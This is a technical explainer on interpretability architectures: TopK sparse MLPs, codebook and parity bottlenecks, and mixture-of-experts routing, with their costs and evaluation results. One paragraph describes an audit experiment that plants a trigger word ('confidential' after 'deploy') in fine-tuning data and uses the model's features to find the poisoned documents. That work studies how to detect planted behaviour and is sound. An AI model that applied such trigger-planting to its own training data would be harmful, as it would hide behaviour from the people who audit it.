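One way to ease the shortage is to make the MLP layer much wider and let only a few of its neurons fire. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with the layer

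$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, whereas SoLU suppresses smaller activations without removing them entirely. With *K* = 2, for example, TopK turns (3, 0.5, 2, 1) into (3, 0, 2, 0). The layer has *M* neurons for each dimension of the residual stream, compared with about four in an ordinary transformer. Its output is a weighted sum of at most *K* columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron.

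Only *K* neurons can fire at once, so a feature spread over several neurons leaves fewer for other features. If *K* is 8, a feature that needs four neurons takes up half the limit. A neuron that fires for both French text and chess moves adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, and correcting the unwanted part takes another of the *K* neurons. If the layer is wide enough to have spare neurons, using one for French and another for chess avoids the correction and leaves more of the *K* for other features.

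Training strengthens this specialisation because only the neurons that fire receive a gradient. A neuron that fires on one group of examples adjusts to that group, which makes it more likely to fire on similar examples again. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same rule to small image models and found that training assigned neurons to groups of examples, much as a clustering algorithm would.

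The same process leaves some neurons dead. They never fire, so they get no gradient and their weights can't improve. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) distinguish two causes in sparse autoencoders, where the mechanism is the same. Some neurons have a negative input on every example, so the ReLU sets their output to zero. Others have positive inputs but never rank among the top *K*. Both problems are severe when the layer's input has a large component that hardly changes between examples, because the neurons best aligned with that component then rank in the top *K* every time. In the limit, only *K* neurons ever fire. With *K* = 8 in a layer of 8,192 neurons, 99.9% would be dead.

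To avoid dead neurons, Makhzani and Frey started with a large *K*, so that every neuron got some training, and lowered it gradually. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the dead neurons of their sparse autoencoder to match examples that it reconstructed poorly. Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler form of resampling, in which every 1,000 steps they gave new random weights to any neuron that had fired on fewer than five in a million tokens.

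### What sparsity costs in width

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small transformers, with five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They combined seven widths, from *M* = 1 to *M* = 64, with five settings of *K*: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. The final loss on held-out stories roughly followed

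$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}.$$

If *K* falls from 64 to 8, the last factor rises by $8^{0.015}$, or about 3%. To keep the loss the same, the width has to grow by a factor of

$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3.$$

The ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents give values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss across the 35 models, but the effect of *K* is small enough for the formula's errors to matter. For the model the researchers chose to study, with *M* = 32 and *K* = 8, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That gap is about half the effect of reducing *K* from 64 to 8.

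The factor of 2.3 also understates the interpretability tax, because a layer with 64 active neurons is already sparse. The ordinary model with the same loss as the chosen sparse model has *M* = 4 and no limit on *K*. The sparse model therefore needs eight times as many MLP neurons, and has about 21 million MLP weights compared with 2.6 million. Skipping the zeros saves computation only on the output side, since the layer has to compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the largest eight. The sparse model's MLP layers therefore take at least four times as much computation as the ordinary model's.

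Width cannot grow indefinitely either. At *M* = 32 and *K* = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead despite the resampling, and at *M* = 64 the share rose to 22.9%. Simon and colleagues point out that when many features of a sparse autoencoder die, the remaining features have to take over their role, which may bring superposition back.

Engineers who want speed rather than interpretability have reduced the computation. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses only half of the input dimensions to choose the active neurons, and it avoids sorting the activations by estimating the cut-off from their mean and spread. The model followed Gemma 2's training recipe and nearly matched its quality with 8% of MLP neurons active. You, Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons were easier to interpret. The Sparse Transformer is much sparser, with about 0.1% of its neurons active.

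Limiting the residual stream itself seems to hurt performance more. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest entries of the vector that most layers pass on, in models with up to 24 layers trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. Neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens, but perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 9.33 to 11.63 in the largest model. An ordinary model with half as many dimensions reached 11.76, so the limit cancelled nearly all the benefit of doubling the width. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the scores on such tests as competitive.

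### How well a description predicts a neuron

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each neuron based on the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

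| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, *M* = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, *M* = 32, *K* = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons can be active. Widening the dense model eightfold raised the score by 0.06, and adding the limit raised it by another 0.20. Part of the second gain may be an artifact of the test, because a neuron that almost never fires is easier to predict than one that fires weakly on a large share of ordinary text.

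The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Unlike the SoLU ratings, this check included weak activations. The neuron for morals fires on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of that strength it still fires on related phrases such as "learned that". Another neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise ("something they had never seen before:"), but its weakest examples include "it" in a remark about a flickering light.

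High scores also need caution because sparse units can score highly without having learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same first author, kept an autoencoder's dictionary directions close to their random starting values throughout training. The autoencoder's features still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after normal training. This is an imperfect parallel to the Sparse Transformer, whose neurons carry out the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features may be artefacts of the decoding. But a score of 0.866 shows only that people can describe when the neurons fire, not that the neurons match the separate features of the text. A transformer with the same limit on active neurons and frozen random input weights would be a useful control.

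In chess, neurons can be tested against known facts about the board. For *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models on written game records and measured how well the best single neuron detected each property of the position. Wider MLP layers did better, and sparser activations usually also helped, particularly in larger models. A model with *M* = 16 scored 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder trained on a model with *M* = 4 scored 0.45 at a similar total size. The sparsest setting was not always the best, so lowering *K* further won't necessarily make neurons clearer.

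### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

If each neuron does one job, a few neurons should be enough to explain a prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to a circuit until the circuit reproduced at least 95% of the probability with every other MLP neuron set to zero. The resulting circuit has 11 neurons. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a character being hungry, and the last few make verbs such as "eat" more likely.

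Of 16 such prompts, 15 reached the 95% mark within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range from 3 to 49. At most eight neurons fire per layer at each token, so a ten-token prompt involves at most about 400 firings, and 12 neurons is a small part even of those. These neuron counts exclude attention heads. A small circuit also may not include every neuron that contributes to a prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left about 90% of the original probability, so other neurons supported the same prediction.

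The researchers extracted no circuits from the dense model with the same loss, so it is unclear how much smaller the sparse circuits are than dense ones. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons controlled performance on a subject-verb agreement test in ordinary language models, but the task was different and the models were much larger. In a control, removing 11 random neurons barely changed the probability of "eat", but this is weak evidence because about 99% of the model's neurons are inactive on that prompt.

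### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process to see how mixed neurons arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the middle layer, which has 8,192 sparse neurons. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the variance. They then measured which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron fired, and found that about 20 accounted for 80% of the activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

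The figure of 150 follows largely from the figure of 20. If each sparse neuron spreads over 20 dense ones and there are eight times as many sparse neurons, each dense neuron must correspond to about 160 sparse ones. The small spread, only 20 of 1,024 dense neurons, is more informative. The weights of a dense neuron also resembled a weighted average of the weights of its sparse neurons, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons, though that doesn't mean their directions overlapped.

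This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons from features learned on real language. It is weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse layer, not directly on text.

### How much of the 2023 objection survives

A shortage of neurons can explain the mixed neurons in the dense copy, but the cross-entropy argument of Bricken and colleagues can't, because the copy was trained on squared error. The Sparse Transformer was trained on cross-entropy, and its neurons were still much cleaner than those of the dense models. Extreme sparsity therefore doesn't have to make neurons unreadable if the layer is wide enough for its task.

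These results don't contradict the objection that no language model could be *fully* monosemantic, since a layer can have a high AutoInterp score and still contain some mixed neurons. TinyStories also avoids most of the difficulty. Its plots are simple and its vocabulary is small, so 8,192 neurons per layer may cover most of its important features. General text has far more rare facts and names, and by the argument above these would be the first to share neurons. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond models of this size. The most useful next experiment would be to train on broad text, keeping *K* fixed while widening the layer, to see whether the rarest features ever get their own neurons.

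Letting eight neurons fire rather than one also makes superposition possible again. If one neuron fires on A or B and another fires on A or C, the two firing together identify A. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192, so the layer could in principle represent far more features than it has neurons.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the features could still interfere after leaving the layer. Each neuron writes along its own output direction, and the 8,192 directions of one layer share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. By the Welch bound, their root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.062. If eight neurons fire with equal strength and the overlaps have random signs, the dot product of their summed output with an inactive neuron's direction is typically about 17% of that strength. After five layers, up to 40 MLP neurons have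 written to the stream at each token, and the same estimate gives 39%.

Makhzani and Frey prove that dot products always pick out the right *K* features if *K* times the coherence of the dictionary is no more than half the ratio of the weakest active feature to the strongest. Here the product is at least 0.49, so the guarantee could hold only if all eight features were almost equally strong. The model can work well without this guarantee, because it covers the worst case and later layers don't need to recover every neuron separately.

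Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that the features are hard to separate once the layer has added them together, although they did not measure the overlap between output directions. They gave a sparse autoencoder the outputs of the middle layer, along with the correct number of features and the correct *K*. The average cosine similarity between a true output direction and the closest one it found was 0.465. A similar network that received only the layer's input, and learned to predict the outputs from it, reached 0.709. Some of the shortfall may be due to the autoencoder's training, but the TopK rule does nothing to push the neurons' output directions apart, because it only limits how many neurons write to the stream at once.

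## Sparse bottlenecks with fixed, nearly orthogonal directions

The TopK rule limits how many neurons write to the residual stream, but training still determines the directions in which they write. A stricter design uses a bottleneck like the one Miller and colleagues inserted into Gemma 2. It sits in front of a layer and passes on only a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The layer therefore computes with the dictionary features, and the designer can choose directions that barely overlap.

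### Codebook Features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put bottlenecks throughout a transformer, though they restricted what each module writes rather than what it reads. Each bottleneck has a codebook of learned vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. It compares the module's output *a* with every code by cosine similarity, picks the set *S* of the *k* most similar codes and passes on their plain sum:

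$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

A code is either present at full size or absent. Tamkin and colleagues preferred this to variable strengths, which can let a single direction hold several features, for example if later layers treat weak, medium and strong activations as three different signals. Unused codes contribute exactly zero, so information can't pass through weak activations, as it probably did in the SoLU models. But a property with many degrees, such as how positive a review is, may need several codes.

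The researchers tested the codes on a task with known features by training a small transformer on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. With one code active per codebook, individual codes identified a state with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best single neurons. Swapping the codes in the MLP layers for those of another state moved the model's predictions almost entirely to that state. But the share of valid steps in the sequences it generated fell from 97% to 64%.

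In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, allowing eight codes per attention head raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as for an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55. The codes also made it easy to control the topic of generated text. Replacing the active codes in eight attention heads with codes for football raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

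The bottlenecks also slowed the model by 51% to 69%, depending on the search method, because each one has to compare its input with every code. Larger dictionaries slow it further and take up a lot of memory. A dictionary of 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions contains 67 million numbers. A 24-layer model needs 3.2 billion extra parameters if each layer has a dictionary this size and an equally large encoder to select from it.

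### Computing a direction from its index

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, a GPT-2-style model with a bottleneck in front of every MLP layer. The directions in its dictionary are fixed, and the GPU recomputes each one from its index number whenever the model needs it, so the dictionary doesn't have to be stored. Miller and colleagues had learned their dictionary and penalised overlaps between its directions. Mack and colleagues instead assumed that any nearly orthogonal dictionary would lead to interpretable features, so they could choose one that was quick to compute.

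The sanity checks on sparse autoencoders give this assumption some support. Korznikov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's directions at random values, and its best single features still identified properties of a text with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as after normal training. Reconstruction was much worse, with one type of autoencoder explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85%. However, an autoencoder has to fit a finished model, while a ParityTransformer can adapt all its other weights to the dictionary.

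The formula for direction *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(-1)^{M\,\mathrm{bits}(i)},$$

where bits(*i*) is the index in binary and *M* is a fixed table of zeros and ones, called the seed matrix, with one row for each of the *d* coordinates. To find the sign of a coordinate, take its seed row, look only at the positions where the index has a 1, and count the ones there. An even count gives a plus and an odd count a minus. This even-or-odd property is the parity that gives the model its name.

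The table shows a small made-up example with eight dimensions and four-bit indices, which is enough for 16 directions.

| Seed row | Index 4 (0100) | Index 5 (0101) | Index 6 (0110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | + | + | + |
| 0010 | + | + | − |
| 0100 | − | − | − |
| 0110 | − | − | + |
| 1000 | + | + | + |
| 1010 | + | + | − |
| 1101 | − | + | − |
| 1111 | − | + | + |

Index 5 has ones in the second and fourth positions. The seed row 0100 has a single one in those positions, so the sign is minus. The row 1101 has two, so the sign is plus. Every entry has size 1/√8, so each direction has length 1. Directions 5 and 6 agree in four coordinates and differ in four, so they are orthogonal. Directions 4 and 5 agree in six and differ in two, so their dot product is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.

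Multiplying the signs of directions 5 (0101) and 6 (0110) coordinate by coordinate gives the sign pattern of direction 3 (0011), because 3 has ones exactly where 5 and 6 differ. The same holds for any pair, so the overlap between two directions is always the average sign of a third. All 120 overlaps in this example are therefore limited if 15 sign patterns each have roughly as many pluses as minuses. Eleven are balanced, and the other four split six to two.

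### A limit on every overlap

A random seed matrix would make most patterns nearly balanced, but not necessarily all of them. Mack and colleagues instead used a construction from coding theory that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had suggested. Error-correcting codes are sets of binary strings that differ from one another in many places, so a garbled string can still be recognised. Nearly orthogonal sign vectors need strings that differ in close to half their places, and mathematicians have worked out exactly how close some classical codes come to this.

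The construction requires *d* to be a power of two. Each coordinate then corresponds to one element ξ of a finite field, a number system with *d* elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. The seed row for ξ consists of the binary digits of ξ followed by those of its inverse $\xi^{-1}$ (with zero counted as its own inverse). The overlap between two directions becomes

$$\phi_i \cdot \phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{\xi}(-1)^{\mathrm{Tr}(\alpha\xi + \beta\xi^{-1})},$$

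where Tr turns each field element into a 0 or a 1, and α and β depend on the pair and are never both zero. If just one of them is zero, the pluses and minuses cancel exactly. Otherwise the term for ξ = 0 contributes 1, and the remaining terms form what number theorists call a Kloosterman sum. A theorem that goes back to André Weil limits the size of such a sum to $2\sqrt{d}$, so

$$|\phi_i \cdot \phi_j| \;\leq\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}.$$

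At *d* = 2,048 this is about 0.045. The model uses the coordinate axes as its first *d* directions, which is safe because each axis overlaps with every hashed direction by exactly 1/√*d*, or about 0.022.

For 32,768 directions in this space, the Welch bound is about 0.021, so the worst pair has at most about twice the unavoidable overlap. If every sign were independently random, the worst pair would overlap by about 0.13. The seed matrix has 2,048 rows of 22 bits, takes up less than six kilobytes, and could generate about four million directions. Training never changes the directions, so it cannot increase their overlaps.

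### Finding the active features

The bottleneck also has to select the active features, and scoring every direction would be slow, so the ParityTransformer searches through a hierarchy. The three-level version with 203 million parameters has 131,072 directions in 1,024 dimensions. It starts with the 1,024 coordinate axes, whose scores are the entries of the input vector, and keeps the 16 axes with the largest absolute scores. Each of these has 256 children on the next level. The model scores these 4,096 children by their dot products with the input and keeps 32. It then scores the 8,192 children of those and keeps 64. In total it computes about 12,000 dot products instead of 131,072. The two-level models stop after the second step, with 48 active features.

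Scoring the children takes little compute because each child's index is its parent's index with certain digits flipped. In the table, flipping the last two digits of index 5 gives index 6. The child's signs are therefore the parent's signs multiplied by a fixed pattern, and all parents on a level share the same set of patterns. The GPU can apply each parent's signs to the input once and then score all the children with a single matrix multiplication.

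The hierarchy restricts which features can be active together, since a feature below the top level can only be active if one of its parents is. The researchers randomly chose the rules that link parents to children, and a child's direction is nearly orthogonal to its parent's. The design doesn't make "poodle" a child of "dog", so the model has to learn which concepts to put where. The model can miss an important feature because none of that feature's parents ranked high enough.

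In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features died. To prevent this, the model tracks the mean and standard deviation of each feature's score across the times it was a candidate, and ranks features by how many standard deviations their current score is above their mean. Suppose one feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they score 2.5 and 0.3, the first has the higher raw score, but the standardised scores are 1 and 4, so the second ranks higher. This method eliminated dead features in those early experiments without forcing rare features to fire often.

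The bottleneck uses the standardised scores of the selected features as their strengths, adds up the features' directions in those proportions, and rescales the sum to the length of the original input. The sum only has to help the model predict the next token, not resemble the input as an autoencoder's output would, although one version adds a penalty for poor reconstruction.

Strengths can also be negative. Mack and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of the same index usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they counted them as two features. The two features form an antipodal pair, as in the toy networks of 2022, and the limit of 0.045 does not apply to such pairs. If a text contains both concepts, the index cannot represent them at once.

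### What the bottleneck costs to train

The bottleneck makes ParityTransformers learn much less from each token than dense models of the same size. Mack and colleagues trained their ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The two-level model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.808, while a dense model reached 2.828 after only 3.0 billion tokens. The three-level model, with 203 million parameters, reached 3.133, while a dense model reached 3.135 after 2.13 billion tokens. At similar loss, the ParityTransformers did slightly better on two standard language tests, so the bottleneck does not seem to damage any obvious skill.

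Each token also takes longer to process. The table compares this slowdown with that of a learned dictionary of the same size, which requires the model to store and score every direction.

| Model | Slowdown with parity bottlenecks | Slowdown with learned dictionaries | Parameters with learned dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205M, two levels | 1.47× | 4.62× | 1.0B |
| 205M, three levels | 2.06× | 16.4× | 3.4B |
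| 1.3B, two levels | 1.22× | 3.15× | 4.5B |
| 1.3B, three levels | 1.55× | Out of memory | 14.2B |

Computing the directions therefore solves most of the memory and speed problem of learned codebooks. The model still uses data poorly, which accounts for most of the interpretability tax. The researchers estimate that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as a dense model of similar ability. The lower figure matches their measurements at that size, where the model needed 6.7 times the tokens and 1.22 times the time per token. The upper figure seems to come from the smaller two-level model, which needed 9.4 times the tokens and 1.47 times the time per token. The same calculation gives about 19 times for the three-level model, which matched the dense model's loss more closely.

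The penalty at the smaller size is probably larger than measured. The researchers stopped the small dense model early in a run planned for 10 billion tokens, before the learning rate had started to fall, and loss usually drops noticeably in that final phase. At 1.3 billion parameters, where they tried both methods, a dense run stopped early needed 6.8 billion tokens to come within about 1% of the target loss, while a complete run got there in 3 billion. A complete run of the small dense model might likewise have needed far fewer than 2.13 billion tokens.

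This overhead is modest compared with the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead that Mack and colleagues quote for weight-sparse training, but it is still a lot for a developer already limited by compute. Nobody has measured how it changes beyond 1.3 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports only a small, constant overhead, but for a different kind of bottleneck, built from concepts that people can interpret.

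### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

For most of the interpretability tests, the researchers used a 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer with two extra loss terms, one for reconstruction and one that rewards features whose strength varies a lot. They compared its features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the dense model. The extra terms made the ParityTransformer slightly weaker than the dense model. Its loss was 2.842 instead of 2.828, and it predicted the last word of a passage correctly 26% of the time instead of 29%.

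The results on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, were mixed. In sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can identify a property such as the topic of a text, the parity features scored 0.80, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of autoencoder. The parity features scored lower on AutoInterp, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89. They also did worst on the remaining tests, which measure how selectively one can edit a concept, but the makers of SAEBench consider those tests too noisy for models under two billion parameters. The small advantage in probing is weak evidence of better features, since autoencoders with frozen random directions also do well at it.

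The clearest improvement was in feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. The parity features showed almost no absorption, probably because their directions are fixed, whereas an autoencoder can tilt its direction for "short" to include the direction for the initial S.

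Another test measured how many feature changes it takes to alter a prediction. For example, a model may favour "she" after "The nurse said that" and "he" after "The engineer said that". The researchers encoded both prompts, changed up to four features in one to match the other, and checked whether the prediction flipped. They did the same for prompts about the later of two years and for prompts where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. On all three tasks, flipping the prediction took fewer changes with the parity features.

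Two details of the method favour the ParityTransformer, though. Replacing one active feature with another counts as one change in the parity code but two in an autoencoder, which must switch off the old feature and switch on the new one. The choice of layers may matter even more. On the pronoun and year tasks, the researchers edited only the last token, at layer 1 in the dense model and at layers 6 and 10 in the ParityTransformer. The occupation or year comes earlier in the prompt, and the dense model may not have moved that information to the last token by layer 1. If so, no edit there could flip the prediction, however good the autoencoder. The gap was smaller on the task with two people, where both edits were at layer 11. Mack and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the importance of attention in that task. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts.

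In the steering test, the researchers strengthened the features for each of 100 concepts, such as religion or war, and another language model rated the resulting text. The ParityTransformer expressed the concepts more strongly, with a peak score of about 0.23 compared with 0.18 for the dense model, and its text stayed more fluent as the steering grew stronger. Both scores are very low on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0.5 means only subtle hints of the concept. The researchers also steered the ParityTransformer at every layer but the dense model at only one, because each worked best that way. A plausible explanation for the better fluency is that each bottleneck keeps only the strongest features, so it can discard some of the disturbance that steering causes.

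The researchers also fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer on text in which they had planted the word "confidential" after the word "deploy", and then used the model's features to search for the planted documents. The features worked about as well as autoencoders trained separately for each of the model's 12 layers, and required no extra training. With both methods, however, most of the documents returned did not contain the planted word.

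### Interference between 48 active features

A dictionary with 16 directions for every dimension still puts features in superposition. The parity construction limits how much any two directions overlap, but these overlaps can still add up to a large total when many features are active.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, derived a criterion that leads to a guarantee much like that of Makhzani and Frey, for yes-or-no features and a reader with a bias and a ReLU. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the reader correctly identifies any combination of up to *k* active features as long as

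$$(2k-1)\,\mu < 1.$$

For an overlap of 0.045, this guarantees recovery of up to 11 active features, while the two-level ParityTransformer activates 48. Even if every overlap equaled the Welch bound, the guarantee would cover only 23. These limits are for the worst case, and typical combinations are easier to recover.

Even so, by the estimate used above for the Sparse Transformer, an inactive direction has a typical reading of √48 × 0.021, or 15% of an active feature's strength. Among more than 32,000 inactive directions, about two dozen would by chance have readings, positive or negative, larger than half an active feature's strength.

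An auditor can avoid these noisy readings because the bottleneck supplies a list of the 48 active features and their exact strengths. This list fully determines the MLP layer's input. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to estimate such a list and can't be sure that the model uses the features on it. But the list doesn't show what the features mean, and, as Tamkin and colleagues warned, a strength with many possible values can still carry more than one signal. Interference can also still affect what the MLP layer's neurons compute, because the layer receives only the summed vector.

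The bottlenecks also don't cover attention, which reads the residual stream directly. Whatever earlier layers have written stays in the stream whether or not a later bottleneck selects it. Mack and colleagues kept bottlenecks only in front of the MLP layers because, in early experiments, bottlenecks in front of attention gave a similar loss but less interpretable features. If attention moves a feature from one token to another and no MLP layer uses it, that feature may never appear on any of the lists.

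## Separate experts for separate features

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design because it adds many parameters with little extra computation per token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the ten top models with disclosed architectures on Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking site, all use experts. Routing tokens to different experts might also keep unrelated features apart. If it does, these developers get less interference from a design they already use, whereas a ParityTransformer takes about ten times as long to train as a dense model.

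### How routing separates features

A router, usually a single matrix, computes a score for each expert from the residual stream vector *x*. The layer runs the *k* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by $g_e$:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} g_e\,E_e(x).$$

Each expert $E_e$ has its own neurons. If one lists the neurons of all the experts in one long vector, a feature stored in expert 1 has zeros in the positions that belong to experts 2 and 3. The dot product of two features stored in different experts is therefore zero, and with three experts the Gram matrix has the form

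$$G = \begin{pmatrix} G_1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & G_2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & G_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only features in the same expert can overlap. If two experts never run on the same token, their outputs never mix at that position.

Zero overlap between experts does not necessarily reduce the total overlap. Suppose two experts each have two dimensions and store three features, 120 degrees apart. Every feature has an overlap of −0.5 with the two others in its expert and zero with the three in the other expert, so the root-mean-square overlap is 0.32. This equals the Welch bound for six vectors in four dimensions, which a dense layer could also reach. With the number of features and dimensions fixed, splitting a layer only moves the overlap inside the experts, which may not be the best place for it. If one expert handles French and another handles chess, French features no longer interfere with chess features,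 but they can still interfere with each other, and they are often active together.

Interference falls more reliably when experts add dimensions, the route that Elhage and colleagues suggested for designs that spend little computation on idle neurons.

Routing also loses a feature when an input contains two features stored in different experts and only one expert runs. With 20 independent features, each active 10% of the time, 61% of inputs contain at least two active features.

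### A toy network split into experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the 2022 toy network to a mixture of experts. Each expert compresses the whole input with its own matrix and reconstructs it through a ReLU. The output is a weighted average of the reconstructions from the chosen experts. Chaudhari et al. call a network more monosemantic when it has less superposition, whether or not its features line up with neurons.

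Their main experiment used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The summed squared lengths of an expert's feature directions roughly count the features it represents. Dividing this sum by the expert's number of dimensions gives the measure of superposition, features per dimension. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts increased. The expert networks tended to represent about as many features as they had dimensions.

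Part of this fall could come from the formula, which is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}.$$

Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that expert *e* is used and as its average routing weight. The probabilities add up to *k*, so dividing by *k* gives a proper average. The routing weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by *k* would shrink the result by factors of 1, 2 and 5 for the three expert networks, even if nothing else changed. The experiment kept the share of active experts at 20% to 25%, so it tests the effect of having more and smaller experts rather than sparser routing, which the paper's abstract gives as the reason for the difference.

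In a second set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues did vary the share of active experts. They used networks with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert and one active expert, and looked for the sharp switches that the 2022 networks had shown between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The switches were sharp with a single expert but became gradual with more experts, and at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7 some networks showed a mixture of all three outcomes.

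They conclude that an expert network is not simply a collection of dense ones. But the blurring may be a result of imperfect training. They trained ten networks for each setting and kept the best, and they report that expert networks trained less stably. If all ten often missed the best solution, a sharp boundary would look blurred. Each extra expert also added dimensions, so the largest networks had room for every feature.

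### What the split cost the toy network

In the 100-feature experiment in Chaudhari and colleagues' appendix, the dense network had a lower loss than every expert network at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew but did not close. This result is a reason to doubt their suggestion that sparse routing may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

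That comparison held total size equal, and the dense network used four or five times as many dimensions on each input. Splitting a fixed number of parameters among experts made the toy network worse. In the smaller experiments, adding experts of the same size lowered the average loss without increasing computation. The claim is therefore reasonable for a developer limited by computation, but not for one limited by memory.

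Routing did not reliably produce clean features, meaning features free of superposition, either. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no clean feature. Setting the router's starting weights so that each expert received its own set of features reduced this number to 335. When an expert had one clean feature, that feature alone sent the input to the right expert 67% of the time with ordinary starting weights and 100% of the time with the modified ones.

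In principle, a model could remove interference completely by having one expert for every possible combination of active features. For 100 features with five active at once, that would take about 75 million experts.

### Monet: 262,144 experts per layer

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such numbers in real language models by assembling experts from shared parts. A layer has 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and expert (*i*, *j*) joins input half *i* to output half *j*. This gives 512² = 262,144 experts, while the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. In a second version, half of each expert's neurons come from part *i* and half from part *j*.

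These experts are much less separate than their number suggests. Two routers choose the halves independently, and the layer uses every combination of the chosen halves. If it picks input halves 1 and 2 and output halves 1 and 2, four experts run, and it cannot run (1, 1) and (2, 2) alone. Leaving out the output biases, one set of routing choices in the first version produces

$$\Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i)\Big).$$

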